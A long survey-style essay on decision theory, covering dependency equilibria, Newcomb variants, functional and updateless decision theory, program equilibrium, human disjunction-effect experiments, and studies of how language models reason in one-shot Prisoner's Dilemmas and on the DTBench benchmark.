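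The response also treats the joint distribution as something the players select. But if the distribution represents what each player's choice indicates about the other's, it depends on their evidence, and they cannot raise their payoff from −4 to −2 by preferring the better correlation. The large number of equilibria is then less troubling, because most pairs of players would have beliefs that fit only a few of them. In similarity equilibrium with Kundu and colleagues' basic payoffs, for example, fixing b at any value except 1/2 leaves only one equilibrium. The remaining difficulties are how to estimate b and what to do in games where no equilibrium exists.

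### Where the correlation comes from

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator accounts for the correlation between the players' acts, but a dependency equilibrium has no mediator. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that players will be in a dependency equilibrium if they know the game, know that everyone maximises conditional expected utility, know one another's correlated beliefs, and know that the others know these things. But this result assumes the correlated beliefs and does not explain why anyone would have them.

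Spohn admits that his equilibria look like "causal nonsense". If Column saw Row's move before choosing, his choice could depend on hers, but hers could not also depend on his. Mutual dependence would require a causal loop.

Spohn argues that the players' choices can have a common cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both. Spohn locates the common cause in the players' histories. A person's beliefs and desires cause what she does, and two people's beliefs and desires can influence each other long before they act. The two prisoners, for example, may have committed crimes together for years. When the police put them in separate cells, they need not give up the expectations they formed during that time. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn distinguishes actions, which are causally independent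 in such a game by definition, from decisions, which need not be.

A causal decision theorist could object that a player should treat her own choice as an intervention, which in Judea Pearl's theory of causation has no causes. If both players' choices are interventions, they cannot have a common cause. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus reply that decision theory explains a choice by the agent's beliefs and desires, and that a model that leaves out the causes of choices is therefore incomplete.

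This answers the charge of a causal loop well and makes correlated beliefs defensible, but it does not show that Row should use those beliefs to evaluate defecting. The gene in the smoking lesion problem is also a common cause, and many people who accept the correlation between smoking and cancer still think that someone who believes in that correlation should smoke. Eells's version of the tickle defence may also apply, in which case Row learns nothing more about Column from her act once she knows her own beliefs and desires. Spohn bases his case for taking one box on a model that includes the agent's own decision situation, an approach he credits Eells with starting.

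Spohn adds that players are free to break the connection between them and defect, or to maintain it, which lets them justify cooperating. But suppose Row breaks it at the last moment without changing Column's decision. If Column is cooperating, Row gets −1 instead of −2. To rule this out, Spohn has to place the decision to maintain the connection earlier, when the players' states of mind can still affect each other. A causal decision theorist could accept cooperation on those terms, just as she accepts deciding to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast. But she could still ask why Row should keep to the decision once alone in her cell.

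## Acting on what another agent would do

Once Row is alone in her cell, she can go back on a decision to cooperate without changing what Column does. But if another agent has already acted on a forecast of whether she would, her plan to cooperate may have been the best one to have beforehand, even though carrying it out now costs her money and gains her nothing.

### Choosing with the facts in view

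In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second if it expected that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. Otherwise it left the second box empty. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

If the player sees the million, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Her choice doesn't affect the contents, and it gives her no evidence about them because she can already see them. Under either CDT or EDT, she should therefore take both.

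But players who would take both boxes on seeing the million rarely see it. A player who always takes both boxes averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A player who would leave the $1,000 if she saw the million, but take it if the second box were empty, averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Players who find the second box empty never face the choice that the predictor forecast.

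The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a similar case. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to town if he will give her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Being left in the desert is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If he foresees that he will follow this advice, he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him behind.

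Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would nonetheless pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the hitchhiker's death is more vivid than an empty box, and that cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong. To set the moral question aside, one can imagine a driver who has no use for the money and just wants the hitchhiker to burn it.

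*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a more extreme case. Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The player first hears of this after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet Omega again. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has already had his ride when he pays, she gets nothing if she pays, because she could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

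Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If Omega is imperfect but equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, paying is still the better policy at any accuracy above 50.5%.

| Situation | What CDT and EDT recommend | Average result of that policy | Average result of the opposite policy |
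|---|---|---|---|
| The player sees the million | Take both boxes | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| The hitchhiker has reached town | Keep the $1,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| Omega's coin has landed tails | Keep the $100 | $0 | $4,950 |

With enough warning, followers of either theory would try to bind themselves to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which the player loses $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. Followers miss the better result only when they have no way to bind themselves or hear about the arrangement too late.

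### Choosing a policy or an output

In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, which has agents choose policies instead of single acts. The value of a policy π is

U(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes and P represents the agent's credences before she has observed anything. She finds the best policy and then does what it prescribes for the situation she is in. After the coin lands tails, she knows that it did, but she still evaluates paying with the original odds of one half. So she pays, whereas EDT and CDT recommend refusing, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also reports.

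In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present a related view, functional decision theory (FDT), as choosing the output of one's decision function that would lead to the best outcome. A draft of the paper describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

The decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. Other things may depend on the same function. If a working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6,288 and 1,048, anyone who sees 7,336 on one can infer what the other shows, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two results "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators are also pink, their colours are merely correlated, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

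In a causal graph, a follower of CDT supposes an act by changing the variable for what she physically does. A follower of FDT changes the variable for what her decision function outputs, and everything that depends on that function changes too, including an accurate forecast. With the transparent boxes, the follower of FDT supposes that her function outputs "take both" when she sees a full box. The predictor would then probably have left the box empty, so she takes only the million.

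FDT also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem and cooperating with an exact copy. But it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the gene does not compute anyone's decision. Leslie also wanted to cooperate with a double and to smoke in the lesion problem, and FDT gives a reason for treating the two cases differently.

Another case separates FDT from EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that it sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. Under EDT she should pay, because paying would show that she has no termites. The tickle defence does not block this inference, which holds however well she knows her own mind.

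Suppose 10% of houses have termites. Homeowners who would pay get the letter whenever they have no termites, so they lose $900 on average. Those who would refuse get it only when they have termites, and they lose nothing to the predictor. Both groups have termites equally often. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. CDT does so because paying cannot remove the termites, and FDT does so because a different output would not have removed them either.

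Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as if one had. They add that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind if they can. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence and hold that rational plans can be inconsistent over time. They can treat paying the driver as they treat one-boxing, which they think it is rational to resolve on beforehand even though it is irrational to do when the time comes.

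### Paying for nothing

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the best one. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and illustrates it with a case in which an agent who violates it dies.

A woman has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box and had therefore planted the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again. FDT recommends taking the left box.

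Taking the left box is easy to defend as a policy. People who would take it even after reading such a note almost never find a bomb, and they save $100, while people who would take the right box almost always pay the $100. The left-box policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But the woman has found a bomb, and she can avoid it only by taking the right box, even though the calculation favors the left one.

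Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver once the hitchhiker is in town. Anyone who thinks he should pay must therefore reject the principle as MacAskill states it or find some other reason to pay. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats these cases as a matter of cooperating with one's past self, which it considers a reason from outside decision theory. If the hitchhiker cares about such cooperation, paying may be the best option even by MacAskill's standard, but otherwise he still needs a reason to act on a plan that has served its purpose.

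A reader's comment on the *counterfactual mugging* post describes a case in which a policy of refusing does worse however the coin lands. Omega asks for $100 on heads as well as on tails, and either way it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the player would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who would always pay ends up with $9,900 for certain, and someone who would always refuse ends up with nothing. Yet once the coin has landed, the player keeps $100 more by refusing, since the $10,000 depends only on what she would have done on the other outcome. So an agent who always follows Guaranteed Payoffs can be sure of doing worse than one who does not. This argument gives less support for paying in Nesov's original case, where a player who sees tails loses $100 by being the kind of person who pays.

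Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers do well. MacAskill objects that they do not make clear whether they are comparing acts, people or decision procedures. Sjölander makes a similar complaint about the field as a whole, citing Levinstein and Soares among others who judge theories without defining good performance. In the transparent-box problem, the answer depends on what is being compared. People who would leave the $1,000 do better on average, but anyone who sees a full box does better by taking the $1,000 as well. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* concludes that taking both is rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

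It is also unclear how far back an updateless agent should go when choosing a policy. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability that a player meets No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. A player who has met Omega can set p to zero, but then she is updating on Omega's appearance while refusing to update on the coin. If she instead chooses as she would have before meeting anyone, she has to estimate how likely she was to meet each being, and she has little evidence for that.

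### If a calculation had come out differently

A decision function can have only one output for the same inputs, so asking what would happen if it had another is like asking what would happen if 6,288 plus 1,048 were not 7,336. The usual theories of counterfactuals barely cover suppositions that contradict logic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) compared with causal decision theory. Their formula for FDT needs a graph showing what depends on the decision function, and they have no general method for drawing one.

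They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. An agent also only needs to work out how a predictor's forecast would differ, which people seem able to do. This reply is fair as long as the agent does not know what she will decide. It is weaker once she can foresee her decision, because she then has to suppose something she knows is impossible, whereas a mathematician is unsure whether the conjecture is true.

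MacAskill says that when he imagines the closest world in which that sum is false, it has no atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and none where the ordinary one shows a minus sign. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite on the foreign one. On MacAskill's view, whether a predictor runs the player's decision function may likewise depend on how one chooses to interpret its workings.

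Many predictors do not run anything like that function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking players where they come from. FDT would seem to treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. A defender could accept that result, as Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill, but then FDT does not support one-boxing in the kind of Newcomb problem that would be easiest to set up. MacAskill adds that a simple statistical process could be changed into a full simulation in tiny steps, and that it is implausible that one of those steps would reverse what the player should do.

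### When the player may be the simulation

Neal also recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that sorts people into categories and one box against a predictor that simulates them. But he derives these answers from CDT, without supposing that a calculation came out differently. His argument for taking one box depends on the possibility that the player is herself a conscious simulation. The table shows what the real player receives.

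| | She is real; the simulation took one box | She is real; the simulation took both | She is simulated; the real player takes one box | She is simulated; the real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, her taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box, which gains the real player $1,000,000 whatever the real player does. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so under CDT one-boxing is better by

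0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy does not affect this figure. Any credence above about 0.1% that she is the simulation would be enough. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the earlier figure, because her choice is also evidence of what the other version of her will do.

The argument depends on the simulated player caring how much the real one gets. If she cared only about herself, and expected the predictor to switch her off afterwards, she could ignore the possibility of being simulated, and CDT would again favour taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who does not know which of the two she is, and he doubts that it is even coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. But a consistently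 selfish player might not be persuaded, and decision theories normally take an agent's goals as given.

The real and simulated players need not make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and each version of the player independently takes one box with probability p. If p is slightly below 1, the majority will still almost certainly take one box, and the real player will occasionally take both and gain an extra $1,000. Neal calculates that the best p is about 0.99983, for an average payoff of $1,000,000.08. This is only eight cents more than always taking one box would yield, but it counts against the idea that all the versions are one person making one decision.

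The same reasoning extends to Omega. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating the moment when it asks for the $100, and does this only if the coin lands heads. A player who hears the request might be real, with the coin on tails, or simulated, with the coin on heads. If these are equally likely and she cares about the real player, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 under CDT, the same as the policy was worth before the toss. But this doesn't help the hitchhiker. The driver only has to notice whether the hitchhiker is lying, which doesn't require simulating him. When the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, he can therefore be sure that he is real, and under CDT he should still keep the money.

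### Programs that read each other

The driver must also decide whether to make the trip. If it costs her $50, it is worth making when she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the man would pay. She wants to help only someone who would pay, and he wants to be someone who pays only a driver who would otherwise have left him. If both act on these preferences, each one's policy refers to the other's.

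Moshe Tennenholtz formalized such policies in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses an act. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets −1 and the cooperator gets −10. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets −2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects, and Row gets −5 at best. So mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

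CDT can recommend submitting this program, because Row's choice of program influences what Column's program does. Translucent players also expect the other player to respond if they switch, but here the rules guarantee that the other side will see the switch. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself, which is −5 in this game. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium. If Column's program always defects, Row can do no better than to defect too.

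Comparing texts is also fragile. If one player adds a space or uses a different programming language, both programs defect, even if both players wanted to cooperate. It would be better for a program to respond to what the other one does, by following the rule "cooperate if the other program would cooperate with me". Row's program could check this by running Column's. But if Column's program follows the same rule, it has to run Row's program, which has to run Column's again, and so on, so neither ever reaches an answer.

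### Two ways out of the loop

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues avoid the loop by having programs prove things about each other instead of running each other. Their FairBot looks for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

It may seem that two FairBots would each wait for the other, but they cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument is this:

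1. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
2. The formal system can prove step 1, because it follows from how the programs work.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The two programs need not have the same text. FairBot is also safe against a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, and a sound system does not prove falsehoods. However, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would get it −1 instead of −2. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of such programs. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It still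 cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

These programs are idealised because they can search through infinitely many proofs, while a real program must eventually stop. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that the result also holds for limited searches if the limit is high enough. However, searching for proofs may still take far longer than running a program.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) keeps the simulations but makes sure they end. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain has 20 programs on average.

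A defector can exploit the outright cooperation. A program that always defects gets −1 with probability ε and −5 otherwise, which averages −4.8 when ε is 5%. This is still much worse than the −2 it would get by cooperating, and in this game no other program does better than cooperating as long as ε is below 75%. The player who submitted Oesterheld's program gets −5.25 against a constant defector, slightly less than the −5 FairBot would get.

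Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy in repeated games of copying the other player's last move. His program copies a simulated move instead of a past one, so the players need to meet only once. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each simulated program simulates two in turn. The simulations may never end unless ε is at least one half or the programs share their random numbers.

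## What people and language models do

Oesterheld's and Tennenholtz's programs cooperate with copies of themselves because someone wrote them that way. People cannot inspect one another's reasoning as a program can read another's code, and language models (AI systems that generate text) learn their habits in training. In the 1980s, psychologists began testing whether people choose acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them, and researchers now give language models similar problems.

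### Cold water and votes

In the first of two experiments in Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others heard that such people tolerate it worse. The second time, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was associated with a long life.

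According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, the cover story was that everyone has one of two types of heart, and that people with one type tend to be ill more often and die earlier. Keeping an arm in the water does not change the type. The students in the experiment therefore faced something close to the smoking lesion problem, and some of them put up with extra pain to get good news about their hearts.

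This is weak evidence that they followed EDT. A student who notices that she is holding out to look healthy should realise that she would do so with either type of heart, so her endurance is little evidence of which type she has. By the tickle defence, EDT then implies that she should take her arm out when it hurts. The test could reassure only students who did not notice that they were holding out to look healthy, and Quattrone and Tversky connect this behaviour with self-deception.

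In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about who decides elections in an imaginary state with two parties of four million supporters each and four million independents. In the first theory, both parties' supporters turn out equally and the independents decide the result. In the second, the independents split evenly and the party with the better turnout wins. One vote has the same influence under either theory, but only the second makes a student's decision to vote a sign that her party will win. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote.

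Under EDT, this can be a strong reason to vote. If deciding to vote made a student only 0.001 percentage points more confident that each of her party's supporters would vote, she could expect 40 more votes besides her own. But according to the notes, students who read the second theory were also more likely to think that their own vote would affect what other supporters did. Anyone who believes this has a causal reason to vote, though the belief is false. The students were also answering a questionnaire, and they might behave differently in a real election.

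### Cooperating without knowing the other's move

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported a more puzzling pattern in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants played a series of one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, supposedly against a different student each time, and learned the other student's move before choosing in only some of the games. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) gives the cooperation rates and lists several replications. In a later replication, *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026), 72 college students each played 150 rounds against fictitious opponents, 50 in each condition.

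| What the player knew | Cooperated, 1992 | Cooperated, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% | 20% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% | 30% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 36% |

Both times, people cooperated most when they did not know the other's move, though the effect was smaller in 2026. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. It conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a version of the principle behind the well-wisher argument. Under Savage's principle, someone who would choose an act whatever she learned should choose it without knowing. If the 1992 participants met the three versions of each game equally often, then at least 37 − 16 − 3 = 18% of the time they cooperated when they did not know the other's move but defected both when they knew the other had cooperated and when they knew the other had defected.

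People who follow EDT could behave in exactly this way. In one of the 1992 games, each player got 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator got 25. Under EDT, a player who doesn't know the other's move should cooperate if she thinks the other player is more than 57% likely to make the same move as her, whichever move she makes. Once she knows the other's move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she should defect. Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a Newcomb problem in which a computer program had predicted their choices from a database, and 26 took only one box.

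However, the same pattern appears where no other player is involved. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which people imagined having just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Most would play again if they knew they had won, and most would if they knew they had lost, but most declined if they did not yet know the result. Agreeing to a second gamble is no evidence about the first, so EDT cannot explain why they declined.

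### Failing to think through each case

Shafir and Tversky explain both experiments by arguing that uncertain people often fail to consider each possibility in turn, so they do not notice that one act is better in every case. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something even though they know they cannot.

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect in the same dilemma when players stated their beliefs about the other's move instead of learning the move from the experimenter. Stating a belief leaves a player nearly as unsure as before, so under EDT she has almost the same reason to cooperate. If she defects more often after stating a belief, the likelier explanation is that stating it made her consider a particular case.

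Nobandegani and colleagues propose a model of how this might happen. A player imagines one result of cooperating and one of defecting, possibly with a different move by the other player in each, and chooses the act with the better result. The model assumes that large differences between the results come to mind more easily. With the 1992 payoffs, cooperating looks better only if she compares the 75 from mutual cooperation with the 30 from mutual defection. If she thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the model's formulas imply that she makes this comparison about 37% of the time, the rate of cooperation Shafir and Tversky observed. If she knows the other player's move, she imagines it in both results, so defecting always looks better.

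Hofstadter also tells players to compare 75 with 30, but the player in this model does so only by chance. Almost half the time she compares 25 with 85 instead, a pair that someone who expects both players to choose alike would never base a choice on. The model predicts that people who imagine more cases will cooperate less, which fits findings that people defect more often if they score higher on intelligence tests or take time to deliberate. But it also predicts that no one will cooperate when they know the other player has defected, whereas participants in the 2026 experiment cooperated in a fifth of such rounds.

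Other researchers have modelled the effect with the mathematics of quantum theory, because the observed rates seemed to violate the ordinary rules of probability. The overall rate of cooperation should lie between the rates for the two known moves if everyone who is uninformed behaves like someone who knows one move or the other. Nasu and Maruyama point out that uninformed people can be unsure and may then behave differently from both informed groups. Their model uses ordinary probability and can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, which removes the apparent conflict with probability theory. But because the model can fit any such rates, its fit to the data does not explain why people cooperate when they are unsure.

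### Concern for the other player

Some people cooperate because they care about the other player. Researchers asked players in a Prisoner's Dilemma how much they valued each outcome and what they expected the other player to do. About a third had preferences that were not purely selfish. About half of those who cooperated were choosing rationally by the usual standard, given their stated preferences and beliefs. But many players cooperated even though, by their own answers, defecting was better whatever the other player did.

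A fixed concern for others cannot produce the disjunction effect on its own. If a player thinks the other's move is independent of hers, and cares enough to cooperate without knowing it, then for at least one of the two possible moves, she should still want to cooperate after learning that the other player made it. The 2026 experiment therefore tested whether people's leanings change with what they know. The researchers fitted a model in which a person starts with an initial leaning and drifts towards one option while deliberating. They estimated the leaning and the speed of the drift from choices and response times.

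On average, participants' initial leaning towards cooperation was weaker when they knew that the other player had defected, but about the same when they knew that the other had cooperated as when they did not know the other's move. A change in the leaning can therefore help to explain why news of defection reduced cooperation, but not why news of cooperation also reduced it on average. The drift towards defecting was also weaker when the move was unknown, as one would expect if people do not think each case through. The researchers attribute about a third of the variation that their model explains to the initial leaning and more than 60% to the drift.

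The effect also varied with how selfish people were, which was measured separately by having them divide money between themselves and a stranger. For the 12 most selfish participants, cooperation without information was 4 percentage points above the average for the two informed conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the 48 in the middle, it was 12.5 points higher. This counts somewhat against evidential reasoning as the main cause, because under EDT a selfish player has as much reason as anyone to cooperate with someone similar. But 12 people is a small group, and *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* acknowledges a problem with the measure of initial leaning. Participants always pressed one key to defect and another to cooperate, so a preference for one hand could look like a preference for one act.

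People use themselves as a sample when they form beliefs about others. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2009), the same participants decided as both first and second movers. Their own choices as second movers influenced how they expected others to respond, which psychologists call a consensus effect. As first movers, they chose what was best given those expectations. This does not require EDT, because a first mover's choice causally influences the second mover's.

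*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation increased from 23% to 60% as that payoff rose. EDT can explain the increase, because when the payoff is higher, cooperating is worthwhile at a lower probability that the other player will make the same choice. Concern for total welfare can also explain it, as can a belief that others would notice a switch to defecting.

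Participants' expectations were also close to the actual rates. Under EDT, a player who is confident of such a rate and knows of no other link to her partner should defect, as Alice should once she knows how often people like her cooperate. Experiments can therefore change a player's credences, and so what it is rational for her to do if she follows EDT, but they do not show whether she should follow it.

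### Language models and similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues, who proposed similarity equilibrium, gave nine language models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Each model made every decision ten times. Without any mention of similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Response as the score rose |
|---|---|
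| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but fell back to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two acts at every score and cooperated slightly more as it rose |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |

The researchers had another model search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Nearly all players gave weight to their own payoff, and few mentioned the total welfare of both. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases for some models. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as CDT recommends, treating the other player as a separate agent beyond its control even at 100% similarity. The written reasoning fits the players' choices well, though it may not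 reveal what produced them.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they made different assumptions about what that player would do otherwise. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defected. The more common assumption was that the other player would otherwise defect, which makes cooperating better at any score above 50%. Other models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which makes cooperating better only above 75%. The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%.

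Under EDT, a score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about the other player's choice. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but at a score of 100% one cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%. In the main experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. These models were responding to the word "similarity" at least as much as to evidence. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

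Kundu and colleagues also had the five models play one another with similarity scores based on real comparisons. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, scores were low and the models nearly always defected, for an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead judged the similarity itself by reading the other's answers and reasoning on the same questions, the scores were higher and the average payoff was 1.62. This does not show that the models' judgements were accurate, because two players who both overestimate their similarity can do better in a Prisoner's Dilemma than two who estimate it correctly.

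### Capability and attitudes on DTBench

A model might defect against a copy because it accepts CDT or because it has misunderstood the problem. DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a model's understanding and its views separately. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions, most by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test how well a model reasons about problems like Newcomb's, for example by asking what CDT would recommend. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing, and have no objectively correct answers.

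Models that do better on the first set tend to reject CDT more often on the second. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and others with establishing this trend in 2025 and report that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. In a later comparison, the correlation was about 0.8 across all models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The benchmark mostly does not distinguish EDT from functional or updateless decision theory, but models that state a preference usually choose one of the latter two over EDT.

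Nobody has established why more capable models favour EDT more. All models might lean slightly towards EDT, with the more capable ones applying that leaning more consistently. To test this, researchers grouped questions about the same scenario and found that a model's general capability still predicted its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario. More capable models also tend to be newer, so some other change in training could be responsible. Their training data may have included more text by people who reject CDT, or output from other models that already rejected it.

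If the models move towards one answer as they learn more, that is weaker evidence for the answer than the same movement among independent experts would be, because companies train the models on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's output. Philosophers who know both theories well still disagree about which to follow, so knowing what each theory recommends does not settle the question. The majority for one-boxing among Shafir and Tversky's 40 participants does not settle it either, since most people also turned down a second gamble that they would have accepted whether they had won or lost the first.

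### Training a model against its copies

In a 2026 experiment, researchers changed the views of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on decision theory without giving it new arguments. They trained the model on Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of itself with the same instructions. Cooperating lowered an instance's own score by 1 and raised the other's by 2, so each scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone defector scored 2, while a lone cooperator lost 1.

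The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For each set of instructions, the model produced 16 answers. Each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15, and training reinforced answers with grades above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator averages −0.07 against seven cooperators and eight defectors, while each defector averages 1.07 against eight cooperators and seven defectors. The group's average is 0.5, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to defection.

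Defectors score higher than cooperators in any mixed group. If all 16 answers cooperate, each scores 1, but none is above average, so training does not reinforce cooperation. The method compares each answer with the others while holding the rest of the group fixed, much as CDT holds the twin's choice fixed. It gives an answer no credit for groups of cooperators scoring higher than groups of defectors.

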